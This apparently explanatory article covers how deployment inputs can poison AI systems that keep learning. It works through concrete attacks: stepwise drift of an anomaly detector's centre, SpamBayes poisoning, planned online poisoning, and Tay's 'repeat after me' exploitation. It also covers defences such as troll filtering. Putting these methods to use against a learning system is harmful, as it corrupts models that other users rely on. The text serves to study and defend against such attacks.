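# How outside inputs can steer AI models that keep learning after release

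## How a model can go on changing after release

An AI model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers train the model by running it on examples, measuring how far its outputs fall short of what they want, and adjusting the parameters to shrink the gap. Traditionally, they stop adjusting the parameters before release. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "train-then-infer" in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. People who use the released model may get different answers because they ask different things, but nothing they type changes its parameters.

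Other systems keep adjusting after release. A phone updates its record of its owner's face, and a coding assistant learns from the suggestions that programmers ignore. Whoever supplies the data for these adjustments has some influence over how the system changes. That influence is usually slight and welcome, but it can be hostile. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce abusive messages within a day of its release.

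Developers accept this exposure for practical reasons. The data a system receives in use rarely match its training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Niu and colleagues list new sensors, changed surroundings and drift over time among its causes. A frozen model gets worse as the mismatch grows. Developers can also get some information only from real use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 account from the makers of the code editor Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is far easier than simulating the programmer. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward.) The gains in the company's own comparison were modest. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

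Large language models, the systems that generate text, were still usually frozen after release in September 2025. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, observed that month that most providers other than Cursor trained on static datasets or paid people to label data, and gave users a new model only every few months.

### The update loop

A system that changes after release does so by an update rule, a fixed procedure that turns what the system receives in use into changes of its parameters:

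new parameters = U(old parameters, input, learning signal)

Here U is the update rule. The input, called a deployment input, is anything the system receives in use, such as an image, a prompt, a rating or a click. The learning signal is a score or a target that determines which changes count as improvements. For a frozen model, U returns the old parameters whatever the input. Niu and colleagues write much the same equation in a more general form, where the part that changes may also be a stored average or an external memory, and outside feedback may be absent.

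The operator, the organisation that runs the system, writes U in advance. Outsiders supply the input and often the learning signal, so it is unclear who initiates the resulting change.

Cursor has published enough detail to trace the loop in a working product. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key.

1. An input arrives. The model runs on every action in the editor, more than 400 million times a day by Jain's count, and each time it receives the current state of somebody's code.
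2. The system derives a learning signal. In Jain's simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which comes to p − 0.25. Suggesting something therefore pays only when the chance is better than one in four.
3. The rule computes a change. It estimates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average reward, and moves the parameter a small step in the better direction. (The collection of these slopes is the gradient.) Simpler rules do without a gradient and only recompute an average or store a new measurement.
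4. A gate may check the change. An update gate is a test that a proposed update must pass before it takes effect. For Composer, another of Cursor's coding models, Jackson and colleagues run each new version through a set of evaluation tasks and release it if they find no significant regression. Many adaptation methods in the research literature have no such gate.
5. The changed model serves someone, and that person's reactions feed the next round. One turn of the loop takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab and about five hours for Composer.

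The reason for the haste is that Tab's training method estimates the gradient correctly only from suggestions that the current version made, so every update makes the old data stale.

Some changes inside a running model fall outside this loop. While a language model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results in a temporary cache that grows with each word. Niu and colleagues exclude such states from test-time learning because they are part of ordinary computation and feedback does not rewrite them.

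### Four routes from input to update

In online learning, the model changes as examples arrive, one by one or in small groups. Face ID, the face recognition on Apple's phones, is an everyday example, although it updates a stored mathematical description of the owner's face rather than the model itself. Apple explains that after a successful match, the phone may keep the new measurement if its quality is high enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the phone also updates its record when a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the passcode. The passcode acts as a label, the correct answer that accompanies a training example, because it confirms that the face was the owner's.

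Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts a released model to the data it currently has to classify. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, stress that these data carry no labels and that the adjustment comes before the predictions. For example, when a car drives into snow, nobody is there to label the white, blurred images from its camera, so the method has to work from the images themselves. It may recompute the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals (batch normalization), or adjust some parameters to make predictions more confident. The second approach assumes that confident predictions are usually right, and Niu and colleagues warn that it can reinforce confident mistakes.

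Test-time training (TTT) trains a model on a request, or on data related to it, before the system answers. Suppose a student gives a language model a sheet of competition mathematics problems without an answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model produces many candidate answers to each problem, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each candidate that matches it gets a reward of 1, every other candidate gets 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The operator may then keep the new parameters or discard them. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tests this method, taking the most common answer from 64 candidates.

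Writers differ on where to draw the line between TTA and TTT. Niu and colleagues reserve TTT for methods that build a side task into the original training, such as working out which way up an image is, and use that task as the learning signal after release. TTA then covers models trained without such a task. Researchers working on language models use TTT more loosely, for almost any training on incoming requests.

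Feedback training periodically retrains a model on users' ratings or on signals from their behaviour. For example, a chatbot may offer two answers and ask which the user prefers. *ComPO* (2024) describes preference tuning, in which developers use such choices to adjust the model's weights so that it produces more of what people generally prefer. Developers can also use clicks and corrections instead of explicit votes, as Cursor does. Jain calls Cursor's method online reinforcement learning, but it is feedback training with unusually frequent updates, because Cursor gathers many reactions before each update.

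Niu and colleagues exclude from their framework systems whose improvements reach users only through a separate offline pipeline. This distinction matters little for outsiders' influence, because a rating can alter the model whether retraining takes two hours or three months.

### Persistence and reach

How much an outside input can help or harm depends heavily on how long the change it causes lasts (its persistence) and whose later results the change affects (its reach). A change may last for one request, for one batch, or until someone reverses it. It may affect later results only for the person who caused it, or for other users too. The entries below describe typical arrangements, and an operator can depart from them.

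| Route | What the outsider controls | Persistence | Reach | Does a person review the update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The input, and sometimes its label | Until later examples outweigh it or someone resets the model | Everyone who shares the model; one person if the model stays on a device | Usually not |
| Test-time adaptation | The input only | One batch if the operator resets the model afterwards, otherwise the rest of the data stream | Anyone with data in the same batch; later users too if there is no reset | Usually not |
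| Test-time training | The prompt or other input, without a label | One request if the operator discards the new weights, otherwise until a reset | The person who asked, or all later users if the weights stay | Usually not |
| Feedback training | Ratings and behaviour, and the prompts that led to them | Until later training undoes it or the operator restores an older version | Every user of the next version | Varies; Cursor tests each new version and monitors behaviour in use |

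How long a model keeps its updates is a separate choice from how much data goes into each one. Niu and colleagues give the example of Tent, a widely used test-time adaptation (TTA) method that updates the model batch by batch. The operator can either reset the model or let the changes accumulate. Frequent resets limit how far errors build up, but they also limit how much the system can reuse what it has learned.

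Even a very short-lived change to a model can affect other people's results. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* that when a system adapts to a whole batch of images before classifying any of them, one person's images can alter the predictions for images someone else submitted. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem, though Wu and colleagues note that they usually perform worse. Face ID makes longer-lasting changes, updating its record as the owner's face changes, but Apple states that the data never leave the device, so a bad update affects only one phone.

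An assistant's stored memory, such as a note that the user is vegetarian, is an intermediate case. It lasts across conversations and shapes later answers, but it does not change the model's parameters.

A less familiar technique also personalises a frozen model. *UPSHIFT* (2026) computes a direction of preference from a user's past sessions and adds it to the model's internal signals whenever that user makes a request.

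### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

Poisoning means supplying inputs to change what a model learns, and so how it behaves later. Evasion means supplying an input that the model gets wrong, without changing the model. A spammer who misspells "lottery" to get one message past a spam filter is practising evasion. He is poisoning the filter if it keeps learning and he fills his junk mail with ordinary business vocabulary so that it starts to block genuine business mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the earliest poisoning attacks to worm detection in 2006 and spam filtering in 2008.

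The NIST taxonomy separates poisoning from evasion by stage: poisoning happens during training and evasion after deployment. This works well for a frozen model, but in a system that keeps learning the stages coincide, because an image submitted for classification is also training data. Wu and colleagues distinguish their attack on test-time adaptation (TTA) from both categories. Unlike evasion, it makes the system misclassify data that the attacker never touched, and unlike conventional poisoning, it requires no access to the training set. For systems that keep learning, a better test than the stage is whether the input changes the model, and by that test the attack is poisoning.

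Prompt injection changes a language model's behaviour through the text the model is reading. Someone plants an instruction in a web page or an email, an assistant processes it on a user's behalf, and the assistant's output follows the instruction. The model's parameters don't change, so a new conversation without that text starts from the same model as before. Khattar and colleagues use "prompt injection" differently, to mean harmful prompts in the stream of questions a model trains on. Their experiments concern poisoning, because that training does change the parameters.

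### What the attacker knows

Experiments on such attacks differ greatly in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which for Vassilev and colleagues includes the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and may only be able to send queries and observe the results. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box experiments measure the worst case, while black-box experiments are closer to what an ordinary user could do.

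Published studies do not always fit these definitions exactly. Wu and colleagues call their setting white-box because the attacker can read the model's parameters and the other images in the batch, which might require a malicious insider. But their attacker cannot access the training data, and NIST's definition of white-box includes that access.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is also distinct from their control over it. Query access to a frozen model only lets an outsider probe it. When a model updates on the queries it receives, the same access also gives the outsider some control over the training data, which the NIST taxonomy lists as a separate capability. The amount of control depends on how the attacker reaches the data. In *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023), the attacker intercepts the data stream and changes the labels before the model learns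 from them. An outsider who submits an image to a TTA system controls only the pixels.

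## Steering an online learner one example at a time

An attacker who poisons a model that learns in sequence can observe how earlier inputs changed the model before choosing the next one, whereas someone poisoning a fixed training set must choose every example before training starts. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider the online attack potentially more severe for this reason.

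The attacker gains a further advantage when a system uses what it has learned to screen its inputs. An input that shifts the model then also shifts the screening standard, so the system may later accept a value it would have refused earlier.

### A detector with a drifting centre

Take a detector that guards a web server by watching a single number, such as how far the size of each request departs from the usual size. It has a centre m, which starts at 0. It accepts a value x if x lies within a distance r of m, and otherwise raises an alarm. After each accepted value it moves the centre a little towards that value:

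new m = m + η(x − m)

The learning rate η is the fraction of the gap that the centre covers in one step. Suppose r = 1, η = 0.05, and the attacker wants to send a request with a value of 4, which the detector would initially reject.

The attacker submits the largest value the detector accepts, m + r, and each input moves the centre by ηr = 0.05. The first input is 1, which moves the centre to 0.05. The second can then be 1.05 and the third 1.10. After 60 inputs, the centre is at 3 and the detector accepts values up to 4. The sixtieth input, 3.95, is far outside the original range of −1 to 1, but it was no further from the centre when submitted than the first input was. If the detector had learned only from values inside the original range, the centre could never have passed 1.

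Honest traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose every honest input sits at 0 and the attacker supplies a share f of the accepted inputs. The average movement per accepted input is then η[fr − (1 − f)m], and the drift stops where the bracket equals zero:

m = fr / (1 − f)

With f = 0.1, the centre settles at about 0.11, however long the attack lasts. With f above 0.5, the centre passes r, so the detector starts to reject the honest inputs at 0. From then on, only the attacker's inputs move the centre, and it can drift without limit.

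Honest traffic also gives the attacker a reason to watch the model. If nobody else used the server, the attacker could list the values 1, 1.05, 1.10 and so on in advance. Honest inputs hold the centre back, so the next value on the list soon falls outside the accepted range, and the attacker has to choose each value from the centre's current position.

The learning rate η doesn't appear in the formula for the resting point because it scales the attacker's push and the honest inputs' pull equally. It still matters because the formula gives only the centre's average position, and the centre moves around that average as the attacker's inputs sometimes arrive in clusters. With f = 0.4 and η = 0.05, the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so a cluster of attacker inputs will eventually carry the centre past 1, and honest inputs can't bring it back. A smaller η makes this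 rarer but also slows the detector's response to genuine changes in traffic.

### How much the detector remembers

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) generalises this example. Its detector measures many properties of each input, and the centre is the average of n stored examples. A new example therefore has a weight of 1/n, so η = 0.05 corresponds to n = 20. The attacker can add inputs but cannot alter anyone else's, and always knows the centre's exact position. The attacker tries to push the centre as far as possible towards a chosen malicious input, and the distance is measured in multiples of r.

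How far an attacker can move the detector's centre depends on which old examples the detector discards. If it keeps every example it has accepted, each new one counts for less than the last, and i attack inputs move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n). With n = 20, a shift of 3 then takes at least 382 inputs instead of 60, and a shift of 6 takes more than 8,000 instead of 120. But such a detector also gradually loses the ability to follow legitimate changes, which is the purpose of updating it.

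If each new example displaces an old one, the centre moves by i/n, at a constant rate. Kloft and Laskov reach this result for a detector that discards an average example, and on average for one that discards a random example. They also tried discarding the stored example most similar to the new one, which keeps the collection diverse and might have been harder to attack. In simulations, the centre still moved at a constant rate, and it moved faster than under the simpler rule when the inputs had many dimensions.

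For an attacker who supplies only a share f of the traffic, they prove the same ceiling of f/(1 − f) as in the one-number example. The honest inputs no longer have to be identical, only to average out at the original centre. The proof does assume that the detector goes on accepting all of them, which the two researchers themselves call artificial. When they drop that assumption they add a safeguard. If the rate of false alarms exceeds a cap α, the system loads a safe earlier state and pauses learning. The average displacement then stays below

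(f + α(1 − f)) / ((1 − f)(1 − α))

which is 0.12 for f = 0.1 and a cap of 1%. The cap works because a centre that has drifted a long way starts to reject honest inputs, and those rejections reveal the attack.

Kloft and Laskov also tried the attack on recorded web traffic. They trained a detector on 250 ordinary requests, describing each by the three-byte sequences it contained, and generated 20 kinds of malicious request with a standard security-testing toolkit. Their attacker controlled all the traffic and assembled poisoning requests from pieces of ordinary ones. To get a malicious request accepted, the attacker had to overwrite between zero and about 88 training examples, or up to 35% of the original number. The centre moved about half as fast as the straight-line formula predicts, partly because real byte strings could only approximate the ideal inputs. The experiment shows how fast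 an unopposed attack can work, but not how likely one is, because few attackers control all the traffic to a busy server.

### Spam filters and face templates

Two years earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the email its staff receive. The attacker can therefore change the filter only when it is retrained, instead of with each message.

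The attacker, like the spammer who fills his junk mail with business vocabulary, wants the filter to block legitimate email so that users switch the filter off or miss a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack works because the filter learns the attack emails as spam, which is their correct label.

SpamBayes scores each word by its frequency in spam, divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate email. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and "tender" appeared in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.02), or 0.09, which marks it as a harmless word. After 101 attack emails that all contain it, the score is 0.52. The attack emails are only 1% of the training set, but they outnumber the earlier spam messages containing "tender" by ten to one. (SpamBayes then smooths the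 scores and combines those of the most telling words in a message.)

In the experiments, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages and filled them with 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate email. But when attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original email combined, which an operator could easily notice.

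A more focused attack uses only words that the attacker expects in one particular email. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack emails to a 5,000-message inbox and tried to block 20 target emails, one at a time. Guessing 30% of the words in each target was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

Face recognition that updates itself, such as Apple's Face ID, works much like the drifting detector, with the stored description of the owner's face (the template) in place of the centre. In principle, a series of intermediate faces could shift the template from the owner's face to somebody else's. This is harder than choosing a number, because the attacker has to present each intermediate face to a camera while the owner keeps using the device.

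Apple's phones discard each new face measurement after a limited number of matches, so no single update lasts long. After a near match, the phone learns from the new face only if someone then enters the passcode. This requirement keeps strangers out, but it protects less against a relative who looks like the owner and knows the passcode.

### Where in the stream to strike

An attacker who can alter only a few examples has to decide which ones. Their order matters in a stream because each example updates the model that the earlier ones produced, whereas order hardly matters in a fixed training set. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, study which examples to alter when the target is a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes and takes one gradient step per example.

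They distinguish two settings by what the attacker wants to maximise. In the semi-online setting, the attacker maximises the error of the final model, because the operator runs through the stream once and uses only the result. In the fully-online setting, the attacker maximises the sum of the errors of all the models along the way, because the model is used while it learns, as with a tool that predicts share prices. The attacker can change at most K examples and must keep each within a fixed range. The attacker also knows the learning algorithm, its settings, any defences and the entire stream, including examples that haven't arrived yet.

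To measure how much one example matters, Wang and Chaudhuri multiply together the effects of all the updates between that example and the model they are interested in. Trying every possible set of K positions would take far too long, so they propose three shortcuts:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the example whose alteration would do the most harm, and alters it slightly.
- The Interval attack tries out runs of K consecutive examples and keeps the most harmful run.
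- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack rewrites a block of examples at the start, to teach the model a wrong rule, and then rewrites single examples at regular intervals so that honest data do not correct it.

They tested the attacks on streams of 400 examples from four data sets, including handwritten digits and spam. Incremental and Interval generally did the most damage to the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most damage over the whole run. The attacks were highly effective on every data set except a synthetic one, and they outperformed both an attack designed for fixed training sets and simple label flipping.

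The best place in the stream to attack depended on how the learning rate changed. When the rate stayed constant or shrank slowly, an attack on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream, where few clean examples remained to undo it. When the rate shrank quickly, the attack concentrated on the beginning. Models with quickly shrinking rates were also the most vulnerable overall.

A shrinking learning rate protects whatever the model learned first, whether sound or poisoned, so its effect depends on when the attack begins. The detector that never forgets also takes shrinking steps, but it was the hardest to move because Kloft and Laskov give it n clean examples before the attack, so its steps are small from the first hostile input. Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker rewrite the earliest examples, when the steps are largest, and later steps are too small for clean examples to repair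 the damage.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang and colleagues drop the unrealistic assumption that the attacker knows which honest examples will arrive in the future. Their attacker knows the update rule, the current model and the data so far, but not the probabilities that generate the data. The attacker sees each honest input before the model does and can alter it before passing it on.

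They treat the attack as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The state is the model's current parameters together with the honest input that has just arrived. The control is the input that the attacker passes on instead, and the update rule determines how the state changes. Each step has a cost:

cost = λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (how much the attacker altered the input)

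The weight λ measures how much the attacker cares about the goal relative to keeping the alterations small. The attacker aims to minimise the expected sum of present and future costs, with later costs counting for less.

The attacker uses the data seen so far to simulate a plausible future stream, works out the best sequence of alterations for perhaps the next 80 steps, makes only the first, and then plans again from the new state. Engineers in the car and petrochemical industries use the same technique, called model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried training a policy by reinforcement learning, which takes longer to prepare but needs no new plan at each step.

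One of their experiments is easy to picture. Honest data cluster around −1 and 1, and a model that is looking for the two cluster centres starts with guesses of −2 and 2. Honest data would draw the guesses inwards, but the attacker wants them at −3 and 3. The total cost to the attacker over 500 inputs was:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Alters nothing | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
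| Plans ahead and replans | 1,265 |
| Uses the policy from reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Knows the whole future stream | 1,256 |

Knowing the future improved the attack by less than 1% here. The planning attacker made large alterations early, despite the high penalty for them, to move the model quickly. It then needed only small ones to hold the model in place. The short-sighted attacker never made alterations large enough to move the model. Experiments on ten real data sets gave similar results. Planning 80 steps ahead matched perfect foresight on the seven data sets where the researchers had enough computing power to do it. On the other three, they planned only 20 steps ahead, and the attack did worse than perfect foresight.

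They also prove that the attacker loses at most γBε/(1 − γ)² by having to estimate the data's probabilities, where γ is the discount factor per step, B is the highest possible cost of a single step and ε is the error of the estimate, on a scale from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this limit is 9,900Bε. Since the total cost cannot exceed 100B, the limit is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem that not knowing the future data barely hinders an attacker.

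### How far the model ends up

Margiotta and colleagues use the same control framework to calculate where a poisoned model ends up. A "teacher" supplies correct labels and a "student" learns from them. The attacker shifts the labels towards those a target model would give, trying to bring the student close to the target while keeping the changes small. A number C sets how heavily the attacker is penalised for these changes, so a low C means a strong attack. The displacement d is 0 if the student ends up agreeing with the teacher and 1 if it ends up agreeing with the target.

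For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the answer is

d = 1 / (1 + C)

At C = 1 the student stops halfway between the teacher and the target. If the student sorts inputs into two classes and the target is the exact opposite of the teacher, the student's weights are 1 − 2d times the teacher's. The student classifies every input correctly while d is below 0.5, but gets every one wrong just above 0.5 because the factor turns negative. In this idealised case, an operator who monitored only accuracy would see no warning before the student failed.

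With smaller batches of P examples, the same C gives a larger displacement:

d = 1 / (1 + CP/(P + 2))

For C = 1, d is 0.75 when examples arrive one at a time, 0.55 in batches of ten, and close to 0.5 in very large batches. Small batches help the attacker because this formula assumes the attacker applies the same adjustment to every label in a batch, and a shared adjustment fits each example less well as the batch grows. An attacker who can adjust each label separately reaches 0.75 at any batch size.

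Limiting the attacker's share of the data has a much larger effect. If the attacker can control only a tenth of each large batch, d falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The calculation assumes that the attacker does not know about the clean examples and so does not try to compensate for them.

The learning rate changes the final displacement only by a small correction. As with the drifting centre, it mainly determines how quickly the model gets there.

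These formulas assume that honest data keep the same statistical pattern and that the attack lasts long enough for the model to settle. Margiotta and colleagues found the same general relationship between C and displacement in experiments with networks far more complex than a linear model, using images of digits and of cats and dogs. Accuracy again collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength. None of the models had defences against poisoning.

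Margiotta and colleagues report that "greedy" attackers, who look only one step ahead, do nearly as well as attackers with perfect foresight, whereas Zhang and colleagues found in the earlier control experiments that greedy attackers did barely better than no attack. The two greedy attackers follow different rules. The attacker in Zhang's experiments gives no extra weight to the lasting effect of a change, while Margiotta's attacker multiplies the harm at the next step by a factor that reflects how long the model takes to forget, which is about 50 in the linear experiments. An attacker who has calibrated this factor needs very little further planning, so a successful attack may take much less computation than the control problem suggests.

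### What the attacker has to know

Most of these results assume an attacker with detailed knowledge of the learner.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | The language of the victim's email, or some words of a target email | Send emails that the filter learns as spam |
| Kloft and Laskov | The method and the exact current centre | Add inputs |
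| Wang and Chaudhuri | The algorithm, its settings and the whole stream, including the future | Rewrite a limited number of examples |
| Zhang and colleagues, planning | The update rule, the current model and past data | Alter each input on its way to the model |
| Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | The current model and past data | Alter each input on its way to the model |
| Margiotta and colleagues, greedy | The update rule, the current model and past data | Change labels on their way to the model |

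The attack on SpamBayes is the closest to what an ordinary outsider could do, because anyone can send an email. The reinforcement-learning attack doesn't require knowing the formula for the update rule, but its policy still takes the model's current parameters as input, and few outsiders can read those.

Kloft and Laskov defend their strong assumption by arguing that an attacker who intercepts the traffic to the same server can train a nearly identical detector. Approximate knowledge may also be enough. In the one-number example, an attacker who is unsure where the edge of the accepted range lies can aim halfway, at m + 0.5. Without honest traffic, the shift of 3 then takes 120 inputs instead of 60. With honest traffic, aiming halfway slows the shift, and the centre also settles only half as far away.

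## Tay and other chatbots that learned from the public

In March 2016, people using only Twitter accounts got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. They could not read its parameters and did not know its update rule. Tay became the standard example of the public corrupting a system that learns from conversation, although much of what it posted may not have involved learning.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

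Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and other messaging platforms on 23 March 2016. The chatbot wrote in the style of a teenage girl, and Microsoft aimed it at young adults. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding" and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

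Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the company's earlier chatbot, Xiaoice, was already talking to 15 million people in China. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, later wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the system before launch. Business Insider concluded in *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* that Tay had no filter on the words it could use, but sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*) that it had some filters for vulgarity.

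Tay stayed online for about 16 hours and posted more than 96,000 tweets. Some of them praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or insulted women. Tay signed off just after midnight, and Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets. In its first statement, the company called the inappropriate replies "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* printed another statement, in which Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March, Lee apologised and wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent.

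Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing five days later, and that the chatbot posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers.

### Did Tay learn the abuse?

Tay produced offensive tweets in several ways, and most of them are not evidence that users had changed what Tay said to anyone else.

Many of Tay's offensive posts were dictated by users, because Tay would post whatever a user wrote after telling it to "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried and failed to get an antisemitic remark from Tay, then succeeded with this command. In a similar game, Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, and somebody sent it a picture of Hitler. A program can do both without any change to its parameters.

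The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of text that users had told it to repeat. Ottenheimer (2016) wrote in *Repeat After Me* that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that this kind of dictation was almost always the cause. Users then posted screenshots of only the last line, which hid the command. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so his claim is hard to check. He also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who attributed the command to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library. If Thomas was right, the command was a leftover hand-written rule, not something Tay had learned from users, but he inferred this from Tay's behaviour without seeing its code.

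BuzzFeed News interprets the same command differently. It says users taught Tay hate speech with "repeat after me", and that Tay absorbed it and began to produce it on its own. A system could store dictated sentences and reuse them later, but in the cases the article describes, Tay said what users had just asked it to say.

Other users goaded Tay into offensive replies without dictating the words. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* attributes many of the remarks to goading or dictation and says it is unclear how much Tay learned from hateful users. Goading also works on a chatbot that has stopped learning, so it is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

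Offensive replies to people who had not asked for them would be better evidence of learning. Reports from the time contain only a few possible examples. During an unremarkable conversation, one user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When users tweeted the name "Bruce Jenner", Tay sometimes praised Caitlyn Jenner and sometimes posted a transphobic remark, and The Verge notes that nobody had told it to repeat either. Business Insider reports that a woman shared a screenshot in which Tay called her a "whore", but a screenshot of one message doesn't rule out that another user had told Tay to send it.

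These replies show that Tay could produce offensive statements without a user dictating the words, but not where the offensive content came from. Microsoft had built Tay from public data before launch, and an offensive sentence about Hitler could have come from those data. Tay's replies were also inconsistent. Within 15 hours, it called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism.

To determine whether users had changed Tay, someone would have had to use new accounts to ask both the public version and an untouched copy of the launch version the same neutral questions throughout the day. If offensive answers had become more common only in the public version, its users must have changed it. Microsoft released no such comparison.

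Microsoft also did not publish how Tay learned. Conversations may have changed its parameters, a stock of reusable phrases, or only a record of each user. The launch publicity best fits the last possibility. Fortune reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people, and Walker (2016) quotes a developer's promise that Tay would get smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". If Tay learned only in this way, a troll could spoil only his own conversations. But Microsoft said in its first statement that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", which suggests that the company initially thought learning had played a part. The dictated tweets are well documented, but no one has proved that users changed what Tay said to other people.

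### A coordinated attack or a crowd

In his post, Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. BuzzFeed News partly supports this, reporting that word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan and that groups on both tricked Tay into doing what they wanted. But it also describes the abuse as snowballing, as other people noticed that Tay would say nearly anything and joined in. People who copy a trick they have seen work can produce the same stream of tweets as people who have agreed on a plan.

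The dictated tweets didn't require coordination, since each of them took one person. Poisoning may not have required it either. In the drifting detector example, the centre's resting point depended on the share of hostile inputs, not on whether the senders knew each other. Coordination helps when users would otherwise push a model in different directions and partly cancel each other out, but trolls who draw on the same slogans push in the same direction without it.

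A search for linked accounts might catch an organised group, but it would miss a crowd of strangers. An operator can instead judge each user by their own record, which researchers at Meta tried six years after Tay.

### Telling helpers from trolls

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. It had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet. It also kept short notes about its users, but the notes did not alter the model.

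Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) planned to improve BlenderBot 3 by retraining it on its conversations with the public. They call this continual learning, but specify in a footnote that they would train in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". BlenderBot 3 is therefore a case of feedback training. A hostile message could not change the model's parameters before it replied to the next user, and the researchers had time to examine the data before training on it.

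Users could mark any reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and give a reason for a thumbs down. A safety classifier, a separate model trained to recognise offensive text, checked messages from both the user and the chatbot, and the chatbot changed the subject if either seemed unsafe. Early conversations showed why Meta wanted a defence against trolls. Paid raters judged 31% of users' messages to be bad. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all user messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

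Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed a method based on that last observation in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They tested it by training a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using examples that users had labelled. "Helpers" labelled their examples correctly and "trolls" did not. Paid workers had written the messages for an earlier project, but the researchers simulated the trolls by changing the labels. Each experiment used 200 training messages, about ten per user, and half the users were trolls. In the main version, trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

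The filter works by cross-validation:

1. Split the training messages into several parts.
2. Set one part aside, train a model on the others, and let it predict the labels of the part set aside. Repeat this for every part.
3. Compare each prediction with the label that the user gave.
4. Remove suspicious data and train the final classifier on the rest.

The methods differ in the last step. One removes each message whose label disagrees with the prediction, while another removes everything from a user whose labels disagree too often. The most successful method combined the two by dropping the worst users and then removing the remaining users' messages whose labels disagreed with the prediction.

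The model that checks the labels has also learned from the trolls, so its checks can be wrong. Suppose it predicts correctly 70% of the time. Its predictions will then differ from 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of a troll's, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that a user is a troll. Ten labels from the same user give much stronger evidence. If the model's mistakes are independent, dropping anyone with at least five mismatches out of ten would catch about 87% of trolls and wrongly drop 15% of helpers.

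Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version, which gives each message a score:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

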